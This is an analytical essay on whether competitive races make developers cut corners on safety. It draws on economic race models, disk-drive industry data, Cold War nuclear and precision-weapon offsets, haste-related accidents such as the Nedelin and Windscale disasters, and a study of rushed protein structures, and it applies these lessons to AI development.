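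This argument applies better to firms than to great powers. It requires a prize too small to justify two full research efforts, whereas a state may think its security is at stake. Stafford and colleagues leave the cost of research out of their model, and say it is difficult to find a single historical case in which investment in research became unsustainably expensive for the competing states. If they are right, cost will seldom force a large state out of the race, and the state may stay in long enough to become a dangerous laggard.

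### What disk-drive makers did

The best-known evidence on how laggards behave comes from the computer disk drive industry, where a firm could take customers from its rivals by storing more data on a disk. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the technological leader innovated more, with controls for technological opportunity, firms' difficulty in raising money, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. This fits his interpretation, since firms in those conditions have less reason to react to one particular rival.

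One explanation is that a better drive mostly helps a leader keep its existing customers, whereas it wins a laggard new ones. Frequent changes of leader would not be enough to prove that laggards try harder than leaders. Gilbert (2006), in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, imagines a dominant firm that invests twice as much in research as each of eight challengers. It still has only a 20 percent chance of being the next to innovate, because the challengers together invest four times as much. Lerner's evidence is stronger because he examined the decisions of individual firms. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, that also found firms trying to catch up.

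A laggard's distance from the leaders also mattered. Franco and Filson (2000), in *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility*, summarise Lerner's finding that in the 1970s and 1980s, laggards close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. This is roughly what Fudenberg and colleagues would predict for a race in which leapfrogging is possible.

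The pattern may not have lasted. Wu (2011), in *Innovation Incentives and Competition in the Hard Disk Drive Industry*, compared firms whose largest drives were above the median capacity in the previous quarter with firms whose largest drives were below it. Between 2005 and 2010, the firms above the median added more capacity on average in all seven markets she examined. In drives for business servers, they added 52.5 gigabytes a quarter, while the others added 9.5. These are simple averages, and a firm with larger drives would add more gigabytes even if every firm grew at the same percentage rate. But the number of makers had fallen from ten to three since 2000, and industry experts told Wu that the firms that left had been laggards.

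*Is AI like disk drives*, a forum post, asks whether AI firms will behave like the firms in Lerner's study. If they do, the race will stay close, and the leader will have little time to spare for safety. A reply suggests that small gaps lead to close races and large gaps to something like a monopoly, but that it is hard to say how large the gap must be. Evidence from disk drives can show who innovates more, but it can show little about who takes fewer precautions, because a faulty drive harms its maker and buyers without endangering the whole industry.

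### Launching early to stop a rival

Tan's model is about two sides that are equally advanced, each of which could launch an AGI now or continue its safety research. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on research. In the simplest version, the side that launches first pays a cost I and receives the whole value V if the AGI is safe, while its rival gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, each side loses D. The two payoffs are:

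launching first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

coming second: −(1 − π)D

The shared loss again cancels out, so launching first is better whenever V is above I/π. But a launch has a positive expected value only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the suicide region, because each side launches there even though it expects a net loss.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 8 and D is 200, which makes the thresholds 10 and 60. If V is 40, launching is worth −16 and coming second is worth −40, so both sides try to launch first. Tan assumes that doubling the research time squares the chance of failure, which would lower it from 20 to 4 percent. Launching would then be worth 22.4 and coming second −8, so even the loser of the later race would be better off than the winner of the early one. But neither side can wait safely unless it trusts the other to wait too.

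A side that thinks it is the safer developer has another reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium is D times the difference between the two sides' chances of launching safely. If a side puts its own chance at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, the premium is 20, which is more than the cost of launching. The side would launch even if the AGI had no value, because launching would be worth −48 and letting its rival launch would be worth −60. The premium grows with D, so those who most fear a disaster can be the most eager to launch first. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them is right. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

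The calculation assumes that the rival would otherwise launch immediately. If the rival would instead double its research time, its chance of launching safely would rise from 70 to 91 percent, and the value of coming second would rise from −48 to −18. A developer that launches to protect the world from its rival also has to assume that its own launch will stop the rival's. If the rival launches anyway, the world faces the risks of both launches.

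Tan's equations cannot show whether a leader or a laggard would launch first, because his two sides are identical. He does discuss what would happen if each side could verify the other's progress. A leader that knew its rival was far from being able to launch could take its time, which is one argument for keeping a lead. But a laggard that saw the leader about to succeed might launch an unsafe system first. Stafford and colleagues expect this gamble from a capable and hostile laggard.

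### Which measurements would help

In the models that include enmity, raising it never makes a race safer. The models also suggest that a distant laggard is less dangerous than one close to winning, provided that gambling has a downside. In Cabral's race, a gamble has no added downside, so even a hopeless laggard may as well try. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a gamble risks disaster, and in that of Fudenberg and colleagues, staying in the race costs money, so a laggard with too little chance of winning holds back or quits.

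The two models give different results for close races. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less safe when capabilities are public. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a tie between bitter enemies can be safer than a gap. One reason is that the less capable version can win in the second model, so the leader cannot shut the laggard out by keeping its version more capable. It would therefore help to know how often this happens in AI. Researchers could count how often armed forces and large customers choose a system that is behind the best one available.

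The benefit of catching up also depends on how quickly experience makes a given capability safer. Researchers could compare the first AI model to reach a certain level of ability with models that reached it a year later, to see whether the later ones fail less often. If they fail just as often, a laggard that catches up will be no more careful in practice, and the case for preferring a tie is weak.

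The most direct test would follow Lerner's approach but measure precautions instead of new products. For each major AI release, researchers would need to know how far the developer was from the leader, how long it spent on safety tests and which tests it skipped. The results would support Stafford and colleagues if developers a few months behind test least, and Armstrong and colleagues if leaders with a narrow lead test least.

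## What happened when states used new weapons to offset a rival's strength?

In a simple model of offsetting, a state can answer a rival's new weapon only by building the same weapon. The Soviet Union did this after the United States came to rely on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but failed to do so when the Americans turned to precision weapons in the 1970s. The United States had little reason to copy the new nuclear delivery systems that Russia announced in 2018 to get past American missile defences.

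### Eisenhower's nuclear deterrent

In October 1953, President Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a secret statement of defence policy. In it, the National Security Council (1953) judged that the forces in Western Europe could not stop a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning the region, and that even with the German troops then planned, they would still lose a good deal of territory. The Soviet Union was spending about a sixth of its national product on its military, and the Council did not think the United States could safely spend much more than it already did. The US government had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion, and tax cuts worth $5 billion a year were due in January.

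The Council chose to deter an attack by threatening massive nuclear retaliation. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons to be as available for use as any other munitions, though the Council did not want to announce this. Allies would supply most of the ground forces for smaller conflicts.

The table shows how the two stockpiles grew. The American counts are official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* and its later *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet counts are estimates by the researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, which the Indian disarmament group CNDP reproduces in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*.

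| Year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US warheads per Soviet warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1953** | 1,169 | 120 | 9.7 |
| **1960** | 18,638 | 1,605 | 11.6 |
| **1967** | 31,255 | 8,339 | 3.7 |
| **1978** | 24,418 | 25,393 | 0.96 |
| **1986** | 23,317 | 45,000 | 0.52 |

By this count the American advantage lasted 25 years. It probably stopped working well as an offset to the Soviet army much sooner, because a threat of massive retaliation is less believable when the other side can retaliate massively too. In 1960 the Soviet Union already had more warheads than the United States had in 1953, when the Council thought the American stockpile large enough to base its policy on. This comparison overstates Soviet strength somewhat, because American bombers could fly from bases in allied countries, while the Council expected Soviet bombers to attack the United States on one-way missions. Even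 so, ten years is probably a better guess than 25 for how long the offset worked well.

Eisenhower's advisers expected the American nuclear advantage to wear off. In NSC 162/2, they predicted that both sides would reach "atomic plenty", that this could produce a stalemate, and that the threat of general war would then do less to prevent local attacks. A year later, the National Security Council's *Guidelines Under NSC 162/2 for FY 1956* recorded that intelligence estimates of Soviet nuclear capability had already risen. The Council accepted a temporary advantage because it thought the alternative, a large army, would damage the economy.

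It is harder to tell how far the American build-up caused the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had its first warhead in 1949, four years before NSC 162/2, so the policy did not start the race. Between 1967 and 1978, the Soviet stockpile tripled even as the American one shrank by 22 percent. The wish to catch up could explain that growth, but not the nearly 20,000 warheads the Soviet Union added in the eight years after it had caught up.

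The Soviet Union never attacked Western Europe, but this is weak evidence that the offset worked, because the Council thought a deliberate attack unlikely for other reasons too, including the change of leadership after Stalin's death and unrest in Eastern Europe.

### Precision weapons against the Warsaw Pact

By the late 1970s, the Soviet Union had matched the United States in warheads and still had the larger army. The United States could therefore no longer use a nuclear advantage to offset its smaller army. A US commission wrote in *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988) that the Soviets had "eliminated our nuclear advantage".

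American planners looked for a weakness in the Soviet army's plan of attack. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the army would attack in several waves of armoured forces, called echelons. The first would try to break through NATO's defences, and the second and third would exploit any gap. NATO might therefore survive being outnumbered if it could destroy the later echelons before they reached the front.

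In 1973, the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, began looking for new ways to stop such an attack, as Robert Work recalled in 2015 while promoting a third offset strategy as deputy secretary of defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* describes the resulting plan. Sensors had to track moving tanks far behind the front, ideally at night and in bad weather too. Munitions had to be precise enough to hit such small targets. A ground-launched missile or an aircraft had to carry the munitions there. The aircraft needed either long-range missiles or a way to get close, such as stealth, which makes an aircraft hard to detect by radar. A command system had to connect all these parts quickly because the tanks would keep moving. Assault Breaker, a demonstration programme, tested whether the parts could work together.

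The parts of the American system were of little use separately, so a rival could not match it by copying only its best missile. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that finding a target, passing on its position and hitting it each succeed 90 percent of the time, so that the whole attack succeeds 73 percent of the time. If the sensors find only 10 percent of targets, the attack succeeds 8 percent of the time, and missiles that never missed would raise that only to 9 percent.

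Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, said in 1984 that the new weapons could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing them closer to weapons of mass destruction, according to CSBA, a Washington think tank. A paper from the Center for Naval Analyses reports that other Soviet military leaders compared the new weapons to nuclear weapons in range, tasks and targets. These leaders also expected a future war to be decided in Europe, without involving the superpowers' own territories or nuclear forces. In such a war, Soviet parity in nuclear warheads would not have helped much, because NATO could have destroyed Soviet tank armies without carrying out a nuclear threat that might have been suicidal.

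The Soviet Union understood what was happening but could not build an adequate response. Its officers had their own name, the reconnaissance-strike complex, for a system that joins sensors to precise missiles. According to the Hudson Institute's *Impact of the RMA on Russian Military Affairs*, they were perhaps the first to argue that a revolution in warfare had begun. *The Fab visualizations*, an unsigned online history, attributes the difficulty of building such a system to integrated circuits, which the Soviet Union could not produce in sufficient quantity or quality. That history would be weak evidence by itself, but its explanation fits the American lead in electronics that Harold Brown had hoped to exploit. It also fits the later Russian view, which the Hudson Institute describes, that superiority in this kind of war comes from better sensors and command systems, both of which depend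 on computing.

It may be too strong to say that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American weapons. *Discriminate Deterrence*, a 1988 commission report, warned that Soviet military research would erode America's lead in quality if it continued to exceed American research. The Soviet Union broke up three years later, so nobody knows whether it would have caught up given more time.

It is also unclear whether the offset would have stopped a Warsaw Pact attack, as another article in War on the Rocks points out. The usual evidence that it would have is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the United States and its allies quickly defeated Iraq, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent.

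### Russia's answer to missile defence

After the Cold War, Russia had the weaker conventional forces and relied on nuclear weapons to compensate, as Eisenhower had. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, see this weakness as one apparent reason Russia is modernising its nuclear forces. Another is its leaders' long-standing belief that American missile defences could one day make Russian retaliation less credible.

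That belief comes from a worry about what would happen after a surprise attack. Russia has far more warheads than any existing defence could stop, but after such an attack it might have few left. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and an attack destroys 950 of them. A defence that can stop 40 warheads would be almost useless against the original 1,000, but it could stop all but 10 of the remaining 50. Even a purely protective defence can therefore create a security dilemma.

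The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had limited the problem by allowing the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only one region each, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. In a speech on 1 March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented a set of new strategic weapons as Russia's response to that withdrawal and to the American defences that followed (*Excerpt widely reported section of Vladimir Putin's speech on Russian defense*). RFE/RL reported his complaint that the West had ignored a warning in 2004: "No one listened to us then. So listen to us now."

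There were six weapons, as Cooper, in *Russia's Invincible Weapons*, lists them. Most offered some way around a missile defence. In a video that Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* describes, for example, the Sarmat missile flew over the South Pole to avoid American defences. Kristensen and colleagues and their accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), give the state of each programme in March 2026:

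| Weapon | What it is | State in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Avangard** | A glider that carries a warhead at very high speed after a missile releases it | 12 in silos; deployment began in 2019 |
| **Kinzhal** | A ballistic missile launched from an aircraft | In use against Ukraine, without nuclear warheads |
| **Peresvet** | A laser, possibly for blinding spy satellites | With at least five divisions of mobile missiles |
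| **Sarmat** | A heavy intercontinental missile for up to 10 warheads | Silos nearly ready, but probably no missiles in them |
| **Poseidon** | A nuclear-powered torpedo of intercontinental range | Tested in October 2025, but probably not operational |
| **Burevestnik** | A nuclear-powered cruise missile of intercontinental range | Base unfinished, after nearly a dozen failed tests |

Sarmat has since come closer to service. Russia had planned to introduce it in 2018, but it first flew successfully in April 2022. Liang (2026), in *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*, counts at least three failures before the second success on 12 May 2026. Russia then said it would deploy the first regiment by the end of the year. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks Russia may have loaded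 a missile into a silo in Siberia in June. The satellite images show the loading equipment but not the missile.

The other two, Burevestnik and Poseidon, are further off. Moscow says Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours in October 2025, and in May 2026 Putin said work on both weapons was in its final stage, as Lidovky.cz's *Nová strategická raketa prošla testem, oznámil generál Putinovi* reported. Even Avangard may still need work. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), a research blog, recorded an "attempted" test launch in September 2026, probably of Avangard.

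In 2018 the United States responded by accusing Russia of violating arms treaties (DW, *Putin pledges stronger Russia in election run-up*, 2018). It has since planned larger missile defences, called Golden Dome. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium notes that Sarmat's engines burn for a shorter time after launch, which should make it harder for future defences of this kind to intercept it. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's modernisation and its nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine contributed to American, British and French decisions to enlarge their nuclear arsenals. They do not separate the effect of the new weapons from that of the war.

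The new systems have changed the nuclear balance very little so far. Avangard's 12 warheads are less than 1 percent of the roughly 1,800 strategic warheads that Russia has deployed, and Russia could already devastate the United States with the rest. The new weapons would matter mainly if American defences became much better or a surprise attack destroyed most of Russia's older missiles. They have also given Russia's rivals another reason to build up their own forces.

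### Why the rivals replied differently

The Soviet Union could copy American nuclear weapons partly because it already had a bomb programme. It also had good reason to copy them, because even an inferior nuclear arsenal is very useful. A country with a tenth of its rival's warheads can deter an attack if some of its own are likely to get through. In the terms Abraham and colleagues use for AI races, the payoff for coming second was not far below that for coming first.

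Being behind matters more with precision weapons. When two armies both have them, the one that finds the other's tanks and launchers first can destroy them, so an army whose sensors are ten years behind may gain little from its own precision weapons. Copying was therefore harder and less rewarding. The alternative was to compete in a different way, as Russia later did by relying more on nuclear weapons.

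Russia could also respond to American missile defence by finding a single route that it did not cover, because the United States had to stop warheads arriving by any route. The United States would have gained little by copying Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, since having one would not protect American cities from Russia's. An offset leads to a race for the same technology only when the responding side can use that technology to reduce its loss, as side A could in the constructed game.

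Strong pressure did not always make development fast. Ogarkov saw the danger by 1984, but seven years later the Soviet Union still had no system equal to the American one. Sarmat is eight years late, even though Russia's leaders regard nuclear weapons as the foundation of the country's security. Racing can make a government start earlier and spend more, but a government that lacks factories, engineers or chips still cannot get them quickly.

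### Did domestic politics matter more than the rival?

These facts do not prove that the rival was the main cause. Governments have budgets to balance and elections to win, and weapons makers want orders. Both may use a foreign threat to justify programmes they want for other reasons.

The American nuclear build-up offers some support for this view. NSC 162/2 opens with two basic problems, the Soviet threat and the danger of seriously weakening the American economy by meeting it. When Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security aide, briefed the National Security Council on a draft, he listed both massive retaliation and the internal threat to the economy among its main points, according to a record published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Worry about the budget explains why Eisenhower preferred nuclear weapons to army divisions. But it is a reason to spend less on defence,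 so it doesn't explain why he thought he needed either.

The size of the American stockpile is harder to explain by the rivalry. In 1959 and again in 1960, American factories built more than 7,000 nuclear weapons, over four times as many as the Soviet Union had. This may be partly because many Americans wrongly believed they were behind in missiles. Production probably also continued because the factories existed and each of the armed services wanted its share, though the stockpile figures alone cannot prove this.

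Domestic politics is most visible in the Russian case. Putin gave his speech 17 days before a presidential election. The Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear 'Super Weapons' Aimed at US* (2018) argues that he campaigned on Russia's nuclear strength because the economy offered little to boast about. The weapons took up about 45 minutes of the two-hour speech, and according to the Kennan Institute, he lit up when he reached them. Prestige may have affected spending too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the share of modern weapons in Russia's nuclear forces fell from 95 to 92 percent in 2025, while Putin was more interested in Poseidon, Burevestnik and a new medium-range missile. A leader who cared only about reliable retaliation would probably have replaced the old missiles first.

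An election can explain when Putin announced the weapons, but it is a weaker explanation for why Russia had them. Russia deployed Avangard only a year after the speech, so most of the work on it must have come before the speech.

A better way to separate the two causes is to ask what each country would have built if its rival had lacked the strength in question. Russia would probably have built something like Sarmat anyway, because the Soviet missiles it replaces are wearing out. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium likewise sees Sarmat mainly as a way to keep a fleet of heavy missiles. Poseidon and Burevestnik, by contrast, are expensive and slow to develop, and they do little that an ordinary missile cannot do, except avoid missile defences. Without American defences, their supporters would probably have struggled to make a military case for them.

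Assault Breaker was also designed to counter a rival's particular strength. American industry would gladly have sold the Pentagon many kinds of weapon, but a system for finding and destroying tank columns far behind the front makes sense mainly against an enemy with many tanks. The rival's strengths seem to have mostly influenced which kind of weapon each country chose, while domestic politics and industry had more influence on how many it built and when it showed them off.

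## Did haste make earlier technologies less safe?

The race models predict that a developer who fears losing will take fewer precautions. Haste in weapons programmes clearly contributed to the explosion of a Soviet missile in 1960 and probably to a fire in a British reactor in 1957. There is almost no public evidence that it contributed to a 2019 accident in which a Russian nuclear-powered missile apparently killed members of its salvage crew.

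### The Nedelin disaster

The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, ran on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Crews had to fuel it just before launch, which took so long that an attack could destroy it on the ground. Its successor, the R-16, which The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* calls the first practical Soviet intercontinental missile, used liquid propellants that could stay in the tanks for a few days. These propellants were corrosive and ignited on contact with each other, so the R-16 was more dangerous to work on than the R-7, even without a deadline.

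The R-16 was the Soviet answer to the American Atlas missile. Its first launch was planned for July 1961, and work was ahead of schedule, according to the rocket designer Boris Chertok, whose account Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* follows. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, decided to launch it by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution.

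RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened next from documents and witnesses. The crew fuelled the missile on 23 October. Everyone without an essential job was supposed to leave the pad, but Nedelin, the chief designer and about 150 other people stayed. Safety officers did not feel able to enforce the rule against their own commander. The missile was leaking, and a faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes, after which the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days. The head of the test range later said his team had proposed draining it, without success. No procedure existed for draining an R-16, and draining this one would have made it unusable for another attempt. According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things.

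The crew therefore repaired the missile with its tanks full. The next day they were short of time and ran several tests at once. They had already switched on the batteries and opened the second stage's fuel lines when someone noticed that a sequencing switch was in the wrong position. Turning it back started the second-stage engine, which burned through the full tank below. About 250 people were nearby. The official list plus two bodies found later gives 92 dead, while The Space Review reports estimates from 60 to 150.

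A government commission blamed the control system's design and managers who had been overconfident in the missile. It noted that the crew would have prevented the fire by resetting the switch before turning on the batteries. It also planned to resume testing in November. Its members were senior officials who answered to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader whom Nedelin had hoped to please, so they had little reason to blame the deadline.

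Haste explains the number of deaths better than it explains the faulty wiring. A patient team might have built the same control system and made the same mistake with the switch, but if it had cleared the pad, far fewer people would have died. Rivalry with the United States contributed to the haste only indirectly. It made the missile important, but the deadline was a Soviet anniversary, and nothing the Americans were doing required a launch by then.

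The R-16 first flew in February 1961, five months before the original target, and entered service that November. The disaster delayed the programme, but an official who cared only about speed could still have concluded that the rush had been worthwhile.

### The Windscale fire

Winston Churchill hoped that Britain's atomic bomb would persuade the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, which it had cut off after the Second World War. On 1 March 1954 the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb far more powerful than anything Britain had. As Daxue Sun describes, the British government then pressured its bomb designers, led by William Penney, and the staff of the two reactors at Windscale in north-west England. The government also wanted to test a British hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could ban such tests.

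The reactors were designed to make plutonium, but the new bomb programme also needed tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen. To produce more tritium, engineers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cartridges and ran the core hotter than intended. The heat now gathered in different places, and the thermometers, still in their old positions, did not cover some of the hottest spots.

The graphite in the core also stored energy as neutrons struck it, and operators had to heat the core periodically to release this energy safely. During one such release in October 1957, they heated it a second time and the fuel caught fire. The inquiry committee, led by Penney, interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the published record of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee concluded that the operators had reheated the core too soon and too quickly, and it criticised the instruments.

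The pressure to produce tritium clearly made the Windscale reactor harder to run safely. It's less clear that a slower programme would have prevented the fire, because engineers knew little about stored energy in graphite when they designed the reactors. Physicists have also proposed competing explanations for the runaway heating, which the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident* invites students to compare.

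The reactors did keep one important precaution, the filters that the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on putting at the top of the chimneys. Critics mocked them as an expensive delay, according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*, but they trapped roughly 90 percent of the escaping radioactive material. Even so, the authorities had to destroy milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. Later estimates of the cancer deaths range from a few dozen to more than a hundred.

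Four weeks after the fire, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, and in 1958 the United States agreed to resume cooperation. The British government got most of what it had been hurrying for, as the Soviet government did with the R-16.

### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a Russian naval test range near the village of Nyonoksa killed five scientists and two soldiers, according to *Russia blast radiation caused by Skyfall missile* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019). Radiation rose briefly in the area. *Russia’s Mystery Nuclear Explosion Occurred During Missile Recovery at Sea* (The Moscow Times, 2019) describes the accident as an explosion in a liquid propulsion system.

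The US government gave a different account two months later. Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the bottom of the White Sea (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Reveals Assessment of Russian Explosion*). The missile had been there since a failed test in early 2018. An unnamed source cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that an explosion on a recovery vessel set off the reaction.

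Both governments had reasons to influence how the accident was described. Business Insider reported that Russian officials called for an evacuation and then cancelled it, that they did not tell doctors what they were treating, and that four radiation monitoring stations went offline after the accident. American officials were describing a rival's failure with a weapon they wanted other countries to condemn.

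Neither account includes a deadline or a skipped precaution. The failed test took place shortly before Putin presented the missile in his speech of 1 March 2018, so engineers may have been hurrying to have something to show him, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that. Nobody seems to have rushed to recover the missile, which lay on the seabed for about 18 months.

The accident suggests that rivalry can cause harm without haste. Russia built the missile mainly to avoid American defences, and salvaging a crashed reactor is dangerous even when nobody is hurrying. The R-16's propellants are a similar case. Competition can also lead a country to choose a more dangerous technology. The race models leave this out because they treat safety as a choice about how carefully to build a given technology.

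### Why the accidents cannot show how much haste matters

Accidents get much more attention than programmes in which nothing went wrong. Suppose that 80 out of 100 weapons programmes are rushed, and that 5 percent of both the rushed and the unrushed programmes have a fatal accident. Four of the five accidents will then happen in rushed programmes, even though rushing made no difference. Historians would have to compare the accident rates of rushed and unrushed programmes to find out whether rushing makes accidents more likely.

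Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether haste made earlier technologies less safe. When Marshal Nedelin was killed by a missile explosion in 1960, the Soviet government announced that he had died in a plane crash, and its press did not publish the truth until 1989. Britain kept Penney's full report on the 1957 Windscale reactor fire secret until 1988. Accidents in less urgent programmes may have stayed secret too, so the known cases could make haste look either more or less dangerous than it is.

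Hindsight is another problem. After an explosion, investigators look for shortcuts and usually find some, but few people look for them in a programme that succeeded. New technologies also fail when nobody is racing. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because its unusually slender deck twisted in the wind.

Case histories are better at showing how haste can cause harm than how often it does. At the R-16 pad, for example, subordinates did not enforce a safety rule because their commander wanted to meet a deadline. To learn the frequency or average effect of such lapses, researchers need to compare many similar projects and measure how carefully people carried out each one.

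### What scientists do when they fear a rival

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the database to see whether researchers did worse work when they were more likely to have a rival.

Hill and Stein's measure of quality combines how detailed the experimental data are, how well the proposed structure fits data held back for checking, and how many of its bonds have unlikely angles. The Protein Data Bank calculates or checks these figures, so researchers cannot exaggerate them. Hill and Stein counted a protein as part of a race if a second team had deposited the same or a nearly identical structure before the first team's became public. They also used facts known before each project began, such as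 the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. A high prediction indicates an important protein, which should attract more rivals.

Proteins at the 90th percentile of importance were over 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished their structures about two and a half months faster, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

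Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, which can make them harder to work on, reduced the gap in quality by only about 10 percent. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams had less reason to race, and published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other researchers. Their work on important proteins suffered less than other researchers' did, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

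| | Time spent on important proteins, compared with unimportant ones | Quality of important proteins, compared with unimportant ones |
|---|---|---|
| **University and industry researchers** | 2.5 months less | 0.65 standard deviations lower |
| **Structural genomics groups** | About 2 months more | 0.26 standard deviations lower |

Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition is the difference between the groups, about 0.4 standard deviations. They consider it conservative because structural genomics groups may also have cared a little about being first.

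The structural genomics groups took about seven months on average from collecting their data to depositing a structure, while other researchers took 20. The groups' structures were still of slightly higher quality, so speed itself was not the problem. These groups had larger teams, worked on somewhat simpler proteins, and seldom stopped to write a paper. This fits the earlier point that a developer can go faster by spending more, without dropping its tests.

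The most direct comparison gives a weaker result. Proteins that actually ended up in a race took five months less, but their quality was only 0.02 standard deviations lower, which could easily be chance. Hill and Stein reply that researchers work in secret and respond to the rivals they fear, who may not exist. They therefore relied on the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. Human proteins were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, but this extra competition was associated with quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. That drop is suspiciously large for such a small increase in racing, so human proteins may differ in some other way that affects quality, which makes the comparison with structural genomics groups more convincing.

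Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those randomly assigned to read that a rival was unlikely expected to spend 17 months finishing it, while those who read that a rival was very likely expected to spend 11. The second group's score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 percent lower. A larger survey across several sciences gave broadly similar results. Because assignment was random, the differences can't be due to competitive projects being harder, but the projects were imaginary, and some scientists may not admit that they would skip a check.

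Later teams eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure to rush. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, usually the most uncertain step in finding its structure, other teams let it finish the work without competition. As the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, the custom became too hard to enforce.

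### What carries over to AI

People evidently hurry even when the prize is modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a protein structure received 21 percent fewer citations, a real but limited loss. AI developers who expect the winner to gain most of the market or a decisive military advantage have a stronger reason to rush. But they also have a stronger reason to be careful, because a serious AI accident could ruin the company that caused it, while a biologist loses little if a structure turns out to be poor.

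The protein study also measures average quality, while much of the worry about AI concerns rare disasters. A developer could cut its routine checks slightly and hardly change the chance of a catastrophe, or skip one crucial test and greatly increase it. Mistakes in AI may also be harder to correct. Researchers can replace a poor protein structure with a better one, but a company cannot get back every copy of a dangerous model it has released for anyone to download.

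A similar study of AI would need an outside body to score every model's safety in the same way, and some developers with less to gain from being first, as the structural genomics groups had. Public research institutes might serve if they built models of similar ability. If their most capable models were as safe as their simpler ones, while commercial developers' models became less safe as the stakes rose, that would be much better evidence that haste was the cause than another account of an accident before a deadline.

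## Which weaknesses are states trying to offset with AI?

During the Cold War, the United States relied first on nuclear weapons and then on precision weapons to offset the size of the Soviet army. Several governments now hope AI will offset their own weaknesses, which differ from country to country.

| State | Weakness | Intended use of AI | Result so far | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
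| **United States** | China has more ships, missiles and troops | Let cheap drones operate in large numbers | Hundreds of drones by the deadline, instead of thousands | China mocks the programme, and already leads in small drones |
| **China** | Officers without experience of war, and older technology | Help commanders decide, and control uncrewed weapons | Many projects, none of them tested in a major war | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips |
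| **Ukraine** | Fewer soldiers and guns than Russia, and jammed radio links | Steer drones to their targets after the link fails | Wide use, with many more hits per drone | Russia builds AI-guided drones too |

### American drones against Chinese numbers

In November 2014, US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a programme that officials soon called the third offset strategy. China and Russia had built their own precision missiles, so the advantage the United States had gained in the 1970s was fading. American ships and airfields within reach of China's coast were becoming easy targets. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, hoped AI would restore the lead by helping commanders sort information and by letting a few people direct many uncrewed vehicles.

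The armed services were less keen. The US Navy had planned an uncrewed aircraft that would fly from carriers to watch and strike targets near well-defended coasts, but in 2016 the Pentagon turned it into a tanker to refuel other aircraft. Hicks and Sherman (2026) recall in *Move Fast and Scale* that many people blamed the Navy's culture, though they allow that the tanker may have been the wiser choice. The strategy's name fell out of use after the change of government in 2017.

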